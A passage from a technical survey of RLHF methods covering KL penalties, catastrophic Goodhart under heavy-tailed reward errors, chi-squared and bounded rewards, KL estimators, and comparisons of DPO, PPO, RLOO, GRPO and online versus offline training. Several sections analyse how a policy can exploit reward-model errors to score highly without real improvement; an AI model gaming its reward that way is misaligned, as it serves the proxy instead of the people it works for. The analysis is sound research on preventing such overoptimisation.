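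Their construction starts from the reference model and picks out every response whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold $t$. It raises the combined probability of these responses to $c/t$ and scales down all the others. Since each selected response has a reward of at least $t$, the expected reward rises by about $c$ or more. The KL cost is approximately

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(U>t)}.$$

A higher threshold $t$ makes the factor $c/t$ smaller and the logarithm larger, because the selected responses were rarer to begin with. If the tail is heavy, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, and the KL divergence shrinks to zero. The table shows the KL divergence needed to raise the expected reward by about 10 or more, first when $P(U>t)=1/t^3$ and then when $P(U>t)=e^{-t}$.

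| Threshold | New probability of exceeding it | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 nats | 10.0 nats |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.000034 nats | 10.0 nats |

In the last row, the heavy-tailed policy behaves like the reference model in all but one response in a million, yet its expected proxy reward is at least 10 higher. With the light tail, the same gain requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats at any threshold.

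Kwa and colleagues prove that a language model can follow such a policy, because generating text only appends tokens and the reward depends only on the finished response. They also prove that the average of a light-tailed utility cannot change much when the KL divergence is close to zero. Together, these results show that a policy can have arbitrarily high proxy reward and a KL penalty close to zero while its true utility is no better than the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

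If the reward has a heavy upper tail under the reference model, the target distribution is also undefined, because its normalizing constant $Z$, the reference model's average of $e^{r/\beta}$, is infinite at every $\beta$. A real model with a length limit has finitely many responses, so $Z$ is finite, but a few extreme responses could account for most of it.

The KL penalty can work when errors are light-tailed. If utility and error are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true utility grows without limit as β falls. When errors are light-tailed enough, searching for high scores also finds responses with high utility, whereas with heavy-tailed errors a very high score usually comes from one enormous error. The problem is not specific to the KL penalty, since Kwa and colleagues found the same contrast, under slightly stronger assumptions,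 when they replaced the penalty with a rule that keeps only responses above a reward threshold.

The theorem proves that harmful policies exist, but not that training finds them. PPO has to sample a response before it can reinforce it. In the last row of the table, the selected responses had a combined probability of one in $10^{21}$ under the reference model, so no training run would sample one by chance. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that, with a fixed β, the reward and the divergence would both grow, possibly along with true utility. They are more worried about runs that hold the KL divergence near a chosen value, as some of Ziegler and colleagues' runs did. A policy trained this way can keep raising its reward by making rare errors more extreme or its ordinary responses worse.

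### Whether real reward models have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores of two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and one called Starling 7B-alpha, have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts from Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama texts were both roughly normal, which indicates light tails. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random tokens had light or heavy tails.

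Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's own text. It was so improbable under Llama that using it in 1% of responses would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02, so a KL penalty would discourage an exploit like this.

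This evidence comes from only two reward models, both fairly small. Tens of thousands of samples provide little information about one-in-a-million responses, and the search covered a tiny part of more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences. Light-tailed rewards suggest that the errors are also light-tailed, but don't prove it. Rewards for long conversations or an agent's actions might also have different tails from rewards for texts of 133 tokens.

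The assumption of independence is a bigger problem. Under light tails and independence, true utility should keep rising as β falls, but Gao and colleagues observed a decline. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because error and utility depend on each other, so that the features that lead the reward model to overrate a response also make the response worse. In their example, utility is normally distributed, and the reward model makes large errors on middling responses but none on very good or very bad ones. Although its errors average zero at every level of quality, the highest scores still go to middling responses, and strong optimisation brings true utility back to the average. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked.

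### Chi-squared penalties

One proposed replacement charges more for making rare responses common. The chi-squared divergence is

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y\frac{\big(\pi(y)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The table compares two ways of changing one response's probability, with the probabilities of the other responses rescaled so that the total remains 1. It includes the forward KL divergence because that divergence matters for GRPO.

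| Change | KL | Forward KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 50% to 70% | 0.082 | 0.087 | 0.16 |
| From 0.0001% to 1% | 0.082 | 0.010 | 100 |

One change makes a common answer somewhat more common, and the other makes a response 10,000 times as likely. The KL penalty is the same for both, but the chi-squared penalty is about 600 times as large for the second.

The target policies differ as well. Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives the rare response a reward of 5 and everything else 0. At β = 0.1, the usual target multiplies the rare response's odds by $e^{50}$ and produces it almost every time. With a chi-squared penalty of the same weight, the optimal policy is

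$$\pi(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\Big[1+\frac{U(y)-\bar U}{2\beta}\Big],$$

where $\bar U$ is the reference model's average reward. Probabilities now grow in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially, and the rare response rises only to 0.0026%.

This formula holds as long as it gives no response a negative probability. Multiplying it by true utility and summing over responses gives a simple guarantee:

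$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[V]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[V]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(U,V)}{2\beta}.$$

True utility improves whenever the proxy correlates positively with it on the reference model's responses. The proxy's errors may be heavy-tailed or depend on utility, provided the covariance is finite. If β is so small that some probabilities reach zero, the formula no longer applies and the guarantee weakens.

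In their work on correlated proxies, Laidlaw and colleagues base their argument for chi-squared penalties on this kind of correlation. χPO brings a similar penalty to DPO by adding the probability ratio to its logarithm in DPO's loss. Laidlaw and colleagues also proposed comparing the situations that two policies reach instead of their individual actions. Kwa and colleagues point out that this change does not fix the problem with a KL penalty, because their theorem applies to that comparison too.

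A chi-squared penalty depends only on the probabilities of responses, so it discourages a rare but excellent response as strongly as an equally rare one that exploits errors in the reward model. The penalty is also hard to estimate from samples, because the responses that contribute most to it may appear in few batches or none.

### Bounded and reshaped rewards

Another option is to limit the reward. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the target can multiply the odds between two responses by at most $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The probability of a one-in-a-million exploit with the maximum reward then rises to 2.2% if every other response has a reward of 0. If ordinary good answers also receive the maximum, the probability stays at about one in a million.

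The bound on reward has to apply to each response. Kwa and colleagues show that bounding the policy's average reward instead encourages the policy to exploit errors in the reward model. Once the average is near its limit, the policy can improve its objective only by reducing its KL divergence, and it can keep the average high with the least divergence by producing a few responses whose rewards are extreme overestimates.

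Bounding works well when the reward is only a rough proxy. Researchers training systems on Atari games, for example, commonly limit each change in score to between −1 and 1. Bounding works badly when differences between large values matter. A trading system trained this way would not distinguish a modest loss from a ruinous one. Bounding causes a similar but smaller problem for human preferences, because the policy gains nothing by improving a response whose reward has already reached the limit.

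GRPO also limits extreme scores, as a side effect of dividing by the group's standard deviation. A single outlier among 16 responses cannot have an advantage above √15, or about 3.9, however high its reward. This limits the outlier's effect on any one update, but it still has the largest advantage in its group, and training makes it more likely each time it appears.

### How the KL estimate changes the penalty

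The penalty in the code may not be the penalty in the formula, because training systems estimate the KL divergence from samples. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, studied the two most common estimators. With $s=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ for a sampled token, they are

$$K_1=-\log s,\qquad K_3=s-1-\log s.$$

Let $s$ be a token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. The estimators $K_1 = -\log s$ and $K_3 = s - 1 - \log s$ both average to the KL divergence, because $s-1$ averages zero over the policy's own samples. If a token's probability is 0.10 under the reference model and 0.12 under the policy, $K_1$ is 0.18 and $K_3$ is 0.016. If the policy's probability is 0.08 instead, they are −0.22 and 0.027. Many developers prefer $K_3$ because it is never negative and varies less.

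A KL estimator can be right on average and still produce the wrong gradient. The true gradient accounts for changes in both the estimate on each sampled response and how often the policy samples that response. InstructGPT subtracted the estimate from the reward, which keeps only the sampling part, while GRPO adds it to the loss and differentiates it, which keeps only the other part. The table gives the results when the policy trains on its own fresh samples.

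| Estimator | Subtracted from the reward | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $K_1$ | Correct gradient, stable training | Gradient averages zero, unstable in many runs |
| $K_3$ | Wrong gradient, partial or complete collapse | Wrong gradient, stable training |

Adding $K_1$ to the loss has no average effect, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline from the reward has none. It only adds noise. Adding $K_3$ to the loss does restrain the policy, but with a different divergence:

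$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[-s\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta\big]=-\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a)=\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

This is the gradient of the forward KL divergence for each token, which confirms GX-Chen and colleagues' suspicion about GRPO. On the drink prompt, the forward penalty kept far more of the minority's answer than the ordinary one did. But it also gives the rare response the smallest penalty of the three divergences compared above, at 0.010. GRPO's usual penalty may therefore keep more minority answers but give less protection against a rare exploit. This is only suggestive for long responses, because the equivalence holds token by token.

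Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics with each of the two stable versions, and subtracting $K_1$ from the reward gave better results than adding $K_3$ to the loss. For Qwen at β = 0.05, the average relative gain was 6% on mathematics and 19% on university-level science questions outside the training task. Accuracy fell as β rose in both versions. When training used older samples, both versions stabilised runs that broke down without a penalty. All of these runs used checkable answers, so they test how well each version controls training, not whether it protects against a faulty reward model.

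### Two divergence studies from 2026

In *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (June 2026), Yao, Zhou and colleagues found that a chi-squared penalty can cause problems when it measures distance from the policy that generated the batch. They showed that SPO, which has the same quadratic formula as CFPO, applies such a penalty, weighted by the size of the advantage. The penalty for raising a token's probability by 0.01 is then 5,000 times as large if the token started at 0.0001 as if it started at 0.5. In samples from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, 7.8% of tokens had a probability of 0.01 or less, so these large penalties were common.

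Their method, divergence regularised policy optimisation (DRPO), multiplies the penalty by the token's old probability:

$$\rho A-\frac{|A|}{2\delta}\,\pi_{\text{old}}\,(\rho-1)^2.$$

DRPO penalizes equal changes in probability equally for rare and common tokens with the same advantage. It matched or exceeded the best alternative in all six mathematics settings and outperformed a plain KL penalty in each. Training with no limit did well in some settings, but accuracy dropped in three of the six.

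Yao and colleagues conclude that a penalty's gradient matters more than the name of its divergence. Chi-squared strongly resists rare tokens, which slows learning when the penalty applies to every batch. But a penalty that guards against exploits of the reward model is meant to provide that resistance, so their evidence against chi-squared does not count against using it to keep the policy close to the reference model.

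In *ARMOR* (July 2026), Huang, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B until its accuracy on a separate set of mathematics problems peaked. They then continued training with a KL penalty that used this best checkpoint as a fixed reference. At β = 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, the penalty only delayed the decline in accuracy. At β = 1, accuracy stopped falling, but the model also stopped improving.

The policy had learned habits that solved the training problems but failed on new ones. No reward model was at fault, because a program checked the answers and the reward was the same in training and testing. Huang and colleagues argue that the KL penalty penalizes the policy for producing text to which the reference model assigns low probability, but penalizes it little for abandoning some of the reference model's good approaches. In their runs, raising β reduced the ordinary KL divergence much faster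 than the forward KL divergence.

Their remedy adds one correct answer from the reference model to each group of responses and optimises a mixture of the two policies. They chose checkpoints by their scores on AIME 2024, so AIME 2025 is the fairer test. Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 28.1% to 34.5% for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 15.2% to 18.1% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, though Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained only 0.2 points with a different training algorithm. The remedy requires knowing which reference answers are correct, and a learned preference reward cannot guarantee that.

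### Why reasoning recipes drop the penalty

Huang and colleagues give two more examples of reasoning recipes with little or no KL penalty. DAPO, the GRPO variant in which Yu and colleagues introduced Clip-Higher, removes the penalty. The recipe for DeepSeek-R1 used β = 0.001.

The original reason for the KL penalty mostly no longer applies when answers can be checked. A program that compares an answer with the correct one is as accurate on unfamiliar text as on familiar text, so the policy doesn't have to stay close to familiar text for its scores to be reliable. The reward also has a maximum, usually 1.

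The penalty can also severely limit how much training raises the probability of rare correct solutions. Suppose the reference model solves a problem once in a million attempts. At β = 0.1, the target policy solves it 2.2% of the time, by the same calculation as for the exploit under a bounded reward. The penalty restrains a rare correct solution exactly as much as a rare mistake. At β = 0.001, the reward can multiply the odds by $e^{1000}$, and the target policy solves the problem almost every time. Long solutions make the problem worse, because a penalty on every token adds up over thousands of them. Huang and colleagues say that developers often move the penalty from the reward to the loss to avoid penalising length.

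None of this holds for a reward model trained on comparisons. Its scores become less reliable as the policy moves away from the text the reward model was trained on, and they may have no upper limit. The aim of training is also different. A policy may need to change little from the reference model to learn a preferred tone or level of detail, but it has to change a lot to learn to solve new problems. In Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks, staying close to the reference model was part of what the developers wanted.

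When a policy is trained on a learned reward without a good limit on its distance from the starting model, its performance can decline. Gao and colleagues' unpenalised PPO runs peaked and then declined, as did Qi and colleagues' DPPO runs on AlpacaEval. Some limit is therefore useful, but it need not be a KL penalty. Stopping at the peak worked as well as the penalty in Gao and colleagues' experiment, where the gold model could identify the peak. With real users, developers have to collect new human judgments during training to find it.

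## How much the choice of algorithm changes the result on the same preferences

An optimiser that falls far short of maximising its objective wastes good preference data. In Qi and colleagues' preference runs, DPPO achieved far more reward than GRPO with the same reward model, so a developer would have been wrong to blame the preference data for GRPO's lower reward. But later DPPO checkpoints also produced worse responses, so a comparison of algorithms is more informative when it uses a measure of response quality other than the training reward.

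### Why DPO and PPO can differ despite sharing an objective

DPO solves the formula for the target distribution to get the reward, then substitutes it into the Bradley–Terry loss, so $\hat r=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ serves as an implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, for any reward function there is a policy whose implicit reward differs from it only by an amount that depends on the prompt, which cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared.

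For each comparison, a gradient step moves the policy in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r_{\text{other}}-\hat r_{\text{preferred}}\big)\big[\nabla\log\pi(\text{preferred})-\nabla\log\pi(\text{other})\big].$$

The factor σ is the probability that the policy's implicit rewards assign to the option the person rejected. In the drink prompt, 80% of people prefer coffee. If coffee's implicit reward is log 4 above tea's, each comparison that favours coffee has a weight of 0.2 and each that favours tea has a weight of 0.8. The two groups have equal total weight, since 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.2 × 0.8, so they cancel and the policy stays at PPO's target.

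The loss does not directly constrain responses that nobody compared. Suppose the reference model suggests coffee and tea 49.5% of the time each, and 1% of the time gives a reply that ignores the question. At β = 1, these two policies fit the coffee and tea comparisons equally well:

| Coffee | Tea | Off-topic reply | DPO loss | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79.2% | 19.8% | 1% | 0.50 | 0.19 |
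| 8% | 2% | 90% | 0.50 | 3.84 |

PPO treats the two policies very differently. During training, the second policy would keep producing the off-topic reply, and each time the reward model would score it and the KL penalty would subtract 4.5 from the score. That policy could be PPO's target only if the reward model scored the off-topic reply about 6.3 points above coffee.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, present this weakness as a theorem. They argue that every policy PPO can find also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot find every policy that minimises it. Their proof of the second claim uses a response that has zero probability under the reference model. But a real language model gives every response some probability, and any policy that minimises the DPO loss is then also PPO's target for some reward model that fits the comparisons equally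 well. In practice, therefore, the two methods differ because of how a reward model generalises to new responses and because PPO samples those responses, not because of the gap the theorem describes.

Xu and colleagues also ran a simulation with eight prompts and eight possible responses. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the comparison data from 11% to 23%. The reward model also overrated some responses outside the data, but the KL penalty kept PPO from producing them often.

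### Two early comparisons with opposite results

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023 and reported that it optimised the shared objective better than PPO did. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. Across 22 training runs, they recorded how much reward each method achieved at each KL divergence from the reference model. DPO achieved the highest reward at every divergence, even compared with a version of PPO that trained directly on the classifier's scores.

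This last result must come from an optimisation failure. With the true reward, PPO's target distribution has the highest possible expected reward for its KL divergence, so another method can do better only if PPO didn't reach its target. The experiment is good evidence that PPO was hard to run well in 2023, but weaker evidence about what PPO can do.

On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated DPO's output better than human-written summaries about 61% of the time, and PPO's 57% of the time. Human judges chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time.

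Xu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion a year later, after working out which adjustments PPO needs. They rescaled the advantages in each batch to a standard spread, used much larger batches, and slowly updated the reference model toward the policy. The table shows the results as they added these changes one at a time. The dialogue scores come from a reward model not used in training, and the programming column gives the share of introductory problems that the model solved in at least one of five attempts.

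| | Dialogue (Llama 2 7B) | Programming (Code Llama 34B) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.532 | 38.6% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% |
| With normalised advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% |
| With larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3% |
| With a moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% |

Basic PPO accounted for 94% of the total gain on dialogue, where the training reward came from human comparisons. But it halved the success rate on programming, where the reward depended on whether the code passed its tests, and only the tuned version improved the result. The moving reference model also changes the objective, because the KL penalty no longer measures distance from a fixed starting point.

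The tuned PPO beat DPO on dialogue, where DPO scored 0.611. GPT-4 preferred PPO's responses 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, and rated the rest as ties. The gap was wider on a safety dataset. When both methods started from a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on general instructions, PPO's responses were safe 99.5% of the time and DPO's 55.4%.

Much of DPO's trouble there came from a mismatch between the starting model and the comparison data. Without changing the loss function, Xu and colleagues raised DPO's safety rate to 71.8% by first fine-tuning the starting model on safe responses from the dataset. Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised it to 80.8%. Also removing pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8% but made the model much less helpful.

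DPO's ranking also depended on the task. Xu and colleagues tested an iterative version, which generates new responses, labels them and trains on them. On dialogue, it improved on the starting model and came close to PPO. On CodeContests, a competitive programming benchmark, it solved 3.2% of problems, while the starting model solved 15.2%, PPO 22.4% and ordinary DPO none. The CodeContests results involve no human preferences, so a developer who used them to choose an algorithm for a chatbot would be relying on results from a different problem.

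### Whether a simpler method than PPO is enough

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to Basics* that many of PPO's features address a problem RLHF doesn't have. PPO's designers built it for policies that start out random, whose gradient estimates are so noisy that one bad update can ruin a training run. A fine-tuned language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, so its gradient estimates should be less noisy, and methods close to plain REINFORCE should work.

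Ahmadian and colleagues found that the clip was active less than 5% of the time in an average batch. Removing it did not hurt learning, and removing the probability ratio as well gave slightly higher rewards. The clip's effect depends on how far the policy moves before it generates a new batch, and in these runs the policy moved very little, so the results are consistent with the experiments in which replacing the clip helped.

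They then compared complete methods on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, using the same reward model for every method that needed one. The win rates below show how often GPT-4 rated a method's output above the reference summary or the dataset's preferred reply. REINFORCE here subtracts a running average of all rewards from each reward.

| Method | Summaries (Pythia 6.9B) | Dialogue (Pythia 6.9B) | Dialogue (Llama 7B) | Average tokens, Llama dialogue |
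|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 responses per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% | 60.6 |
| RLOO, 2 responses per prompt | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% | 58.6 |
| REINFORCE | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% | 47.2 |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% | 16.5 |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% | 104.4 |

PPO's replies averaged fewer than 17 tokens (last column), which suggests that something went wrong with PPO. Xu and colleagues used the same dialogue dataset, a Llama 2 model of the same size, and the same kind of test against the dataset's preferred replies. Their DPO model won 55% of the time, fairly close to Ahmadian and colleagues' 61.9%, but their PPO model won 57%, compared with Ahmadian and colleagues' 32.0%. The 25-point gap between the two teams' PPO results is much larger than the 2-point gap between PPO and DPO in Xu and colleagues' test.

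The table shows that RLOO, a simpler method than PPO, can get good results from the same reward model with less that can go wrong, which matters to anyone without a specialist to tune PPO. It doesn't show that RLOO beats a well-tuned PPO. RLOO also has to sample at least two responses to every prompt, however. Ahmadian and colleagues relied on GPT-4's judgments rather than people's, and did not study reward overoptimisation.

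### What GRPO gives up with the value function

GRPO and RLOO save memory and computation by using the rewards of other responses in place of PPO's value function, but they give every token in a response the same advantage. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* that these methods have no explicit way to assign credit to individual tokens.

Suppose an answer to the South African question correctly names Ramaphosa and then gives a false date for his election. The value function predicts a reward of 0.4 at the start, 0.9 after the name and 0.3 after the date, and the final reward is 0.3. The average reward of the group is 0.4. Treating the name and the date as one step each, and leaving out the KL penalty, the advantages are:

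| Method | Correct name | False date |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, λ = 0 | +0.5 | −0.6 |
| PPO, λ = 1 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| GRPO, before dividing by the standard deviation | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The setting λ controls how much PPO relies on its value function. At λ = 0, the advantage of a step is the change in the predicted reward. At λ = 1, it is the final reward minus the prediction made before that step. When GRPO penalizes an answer that contains a correct name and a false date, it lowers the probability of the name as much as that of the date. Other samples will correct this, because the name also appears in answers with no false date, but learning the difference takes more samples.

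The credit PPO assigns to individual tokens is only as accurate as the value function's predictions. Ahmadian and colleagues found that PPO's reward rose steadily as they raised λ from 0 to 1, which reduces reliance on those predictions. Brown and colleagues' initial tests of their own method, however, suggested some benefit from relying on predictions.

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, it can lose the strength of a preference. It gives advantages of +1 and −1 to two responses with rewards of 1.01 and 0.99, a near tie in which people prefer the first 50.5% of the time. It gives the same advantages to responses with rewards of 2 and 0, where people prefer the first 88% of the time. If each prompt had only these two possible responses, and the reference model's probabilities were the same for both prompts, GRPO would train the policy toward the same odds in both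 cases. RLOO subtracts an average without dividing, so it keeps the strength of the preference.

Brown and colleagues kept the value function and removed the policy gradient. Their method, KL-regularised Q-learning (KLQ), estimates how much total reward will follow from choosing a particular token $a$ after the text so far, $s$. It writes this estimate in terms of the policy and a value function:

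$$Q(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}+V(s).$$

This is DPO's formula for the reward, applied to single tokens. KLQ generates responses and reduces the squared error between $Q$ and the rewards that followed. Because the policy is part of the formula, correcting $Q$ also updates the policy, without clipping. Brown and colleagues prove that these updates match those of a modified PPO that replaces the clip with a KL penalty on distance from the previous policy.

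In a comparison published in August 2025, KLQ and PPO reached similar rewards at similar KL divergences when used to train Pythia-1B on summaries and dialogue, even though KLQ used settings that others had tuned for PPO. GPT-4o mini picked KLQ's responses more often than PPO's at every penalty strength tested, but each test used only 32 prompts, so a win rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The similar rewards are the firmer finding, and they suggest that two quite different update rules can get about the same result from one reward model.

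The comparison between DPO and PPO now looks dated. Its main results come from GPT-2, Llama 2 and models of similar age, and each depends on how well the experimenters ran PPO. The 2026 tests of DPPO and CFPO on preference rewards compared them with GRPO and RLOO. All four methods generate responses during training. Among published recipes, InstructGPT used PPO for its preference stage and Tulu 3 used DPO. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues observe in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) that developers of the most capable models almost always train a reward model and then apply reinforcement learning to newly generated responses.

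### Whether the loss or the fresh responses make the difference

A comparison of DPO with PPO normally changes both the loss function and the source of the training responses. DPO normally trains on a fixed set of responses (offline training), while PPO generates new ones as it trains (online training). In Xu and colleagues' dialogue experiments, switching DPO to fresh responses raised its score from 0.611 to 0.678, which closed 63% of the gap with PPO. This hints that the source of the responses matters more than the loss function.

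Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used the same loss for online and offline training, so that the loss could not explain a difference between them. The loss was IPO, a relative of DPO that pushes the gap between two responses' log-ratios toward a fixed size instead of letting it grow without limit. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a large model provided the preference labels instead of people. It relabelled four preference datasets, covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. Offline training used these labels directly, while online training used them to fit a smaller preference model, which then labelled pairs of new responses from the policy.

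Online training gave better responses than offline training at the same KL divergence and reached a higher peak on all four datasets, most clearly on summaries and helpfulness. It did so even though Tang and colleagues tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training. Both used the same loss, so the loss cannot explain the difference.

Tang and colleagues then tested whether online training does better because it uses a wider range of responses. They saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly, but training on them in random order did little better than ordinary offline training, except on the chat data. A small amount of shuffling did no harm. The policy apparently has to train on responses that it could plausibly have written at that point in training, and the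 same responses are much less useful earlier or later.

Offline training also barely improved on the starting model when both responses in each pair came from a fully trained online policy, even though these responses were better. Pairs with at least one response from the starting model worked better, which again suggests that training benefits from data close to the policy's own output. The gap between online and offline training narrowed only slowly as policies grew, up to 11 billion parameters.

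Another experiment replaced IPO with a loss that only raises the probability of the better response in each pair. The gap between online and offline training remained on most datasets, but the shuffled data worked about as well as online training. So the loss affects how much the order of the data matters.

The offline policies learned to distinguish preferred from rejected responses, as their loss trained them to do. Used as classifiers, they picked the preferred response in the original dataset 60–70% of the time. The online policies did no better than chance at this but still wrote better responses. During offline training, the probability of the preferred responses in the dataset fell sharply, and the probability of the rejected ones fell further. As in the example with the off-topic reply, the lost probability must go to responses outside the data, and the loss does not directly determine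 which ones.

### What fresh responses add without new human judgments

The advantage of online training is puzzling because the training uses no extra human judgments. The labels on the fresh responses come from a reward model trained on the same comparisons that offline training uses. Swamy and colleagues point out that passing data through a reward model can only lose information.

Online and offline training provably have the same solution under ideal conditions. The main condition is that the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same reward functions. In that case, fitting the reward model and then finding its best policy gives the same result as fitting the policy directly to the comparisons, if the optimisation is exact.

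Their experiments did not match the theorem. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the DPO loss and the same settings for online and offline training. The online version drew 25 summaries for each post, ranked them with a reward model, and trained on the best and worst. The reward model was trained from the same checkpoint and on the same comparisons as the offline policy. Online training had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher than offline training, as judged by GPT-4o.

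A second pass over the data did not close the gap between offline and online DPO, so the gap did not come from extra gradient steps. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training hardly changed its win rate, which is evidence against the idea that having more samples makes the problem easier to optimise.

One test used comparisons between summaries that all came from the starting model. Online training from that model did about as well as offline DPO, since it amounted to relabelling similar summaries with the reward model instead of GPT-4o. But online training that started from the finished DPO policy improved that policy further, because the reward model was then scoring new summaries from a better policy rather than the kind already in the data.

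This works only if the reward model judges new responses better than the policy could. Swamy and colleagues found that it does. On held-out comparisons, a reward model with a single output was more accurate than the same network trained to express its rewards through token probabilities, as DPO requires. It was also better at picking the best of many new summaries.

One proposed explanation for the difference between online and offline training is that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. A reader can tell that a summary has missed the point of a post without being able to write a good summary. If the rule for judging summaries is simple, a network can learn it from fewer comparisons than it would need to learn to write summaries. Online training then searches only among policies that are best under some simple rule, while offline training searches among all policies.

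If this explanation is right, the online advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues first tested this by limiting summaries to two words, which makes writing about as simple as judging, and online training gained at most about 1 point. They then replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which scores a summary by how many words it shares, in the same order, with a human-written one. Online training gained nothing in this test, where judging is as hard as writing because a judge that knew the human summary could simply copy it.

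The ROUGE-L result may instead reflect an inaccurate reward model. The model had no access to the human summaries it needed to predict the score, and an inaccurate reward model would make online training useless however hard the summaries were to write. The two-word test avoids this problem but leaves little room for any method to improve. Both results fit the explanation, but they don't rule out the simpler claim that online training helps whenever the reward model is accurate on new responses.

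The source of the responses accounts for more of the gain than the loss function does, and how much fresh responses help depends on how accurately the reward model judges them. Performance in Tang and colleagues' online runs peaked and then declined as the preference model became less accurate on the policy's newer responses. Swamy and colleagues expect the gap between online and offline training to close with unlimited comparisons, because offline training would then have enough data to learn to write good responses directly. In their tests, the gap stayed about the same whether they used a small fraction of the dataset or all of it.

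## How much the preference data and the reward model change the result

The user preferred GPT-4's answer about the South African president, which differed from the other answer by naming the right person and by advising the user to check recent sources. If every comparison in a dataset pairs a correct answer that includes such advice with a wrong answer that lacks it, nobody can tell from the data whether people were rewarding the correctness or the advice. The reward model may learn to favour the advice, and the policy will then add it to every answer. Adding a few hundred comparisons between correct answers with and without the advice could fix this, but changing the clip, KL penalty or algorithm cannot.

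The main argument for putting the data and reward model first generalises this example. Apart from what the reference model already contains, RLHF learns about people only through their comparisons. If two populations want different things but would make the same choices on the pairs that labellers saw, any given algorithm will train the same policy for both, because an optimiser cannot add a preference that nobody recorded. It can, however, lose some of the information that the comparisons do record.

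This argument sets an upper limit on what training can achieve but doesn't establish how close current systems come to it. A developer with excellent comparisons and a poor optimiser would gain more from replacing the optimiser than from improving the comparisons. An experiment would need to vary both the comparisons and the optimiser to show which matters more in practice.

### Fourteen datasets and two algorithms

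Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, ran the most direct comparison of this kind, though on a model that is now old. They started from Tulu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, and changed the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the training prompts in turn. They tested every trained model on 11 benchmarks in six categories: factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. They then averaged the six category scores to get an overall score.

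To test the effect of the preference data, they trained the model with DPO on 14 public datasets, seven of which are in the table. The last column is the average without safety.

| Preference data | Comparisons | Safety | Average | Average without safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 91.8 | 56.8 | 49.8 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024, users' votes | 34,269 | 58.1 | 51.5 | 50.2 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023, users' votes | 20,465 | 67.3 | 54.7 | 52.2 |
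| HelpSteer, human ratings | 9,270 | 92.5 | 58.0 | 51.1 |
| HH-RLHF, human choices | 158,530 | 93.1 | 58.1 | 51.1 |
| Nectar, synthetic | 180,099 | 93.1 | 59.2 | 52.5 |
| UltraFeedback, one overall score | 60,908 | 92.1 | 60.3 | 53.9 |
| UltraFeedback, average of separate scores | 60,908 | 91.9 | 61.0 | 54.8 |

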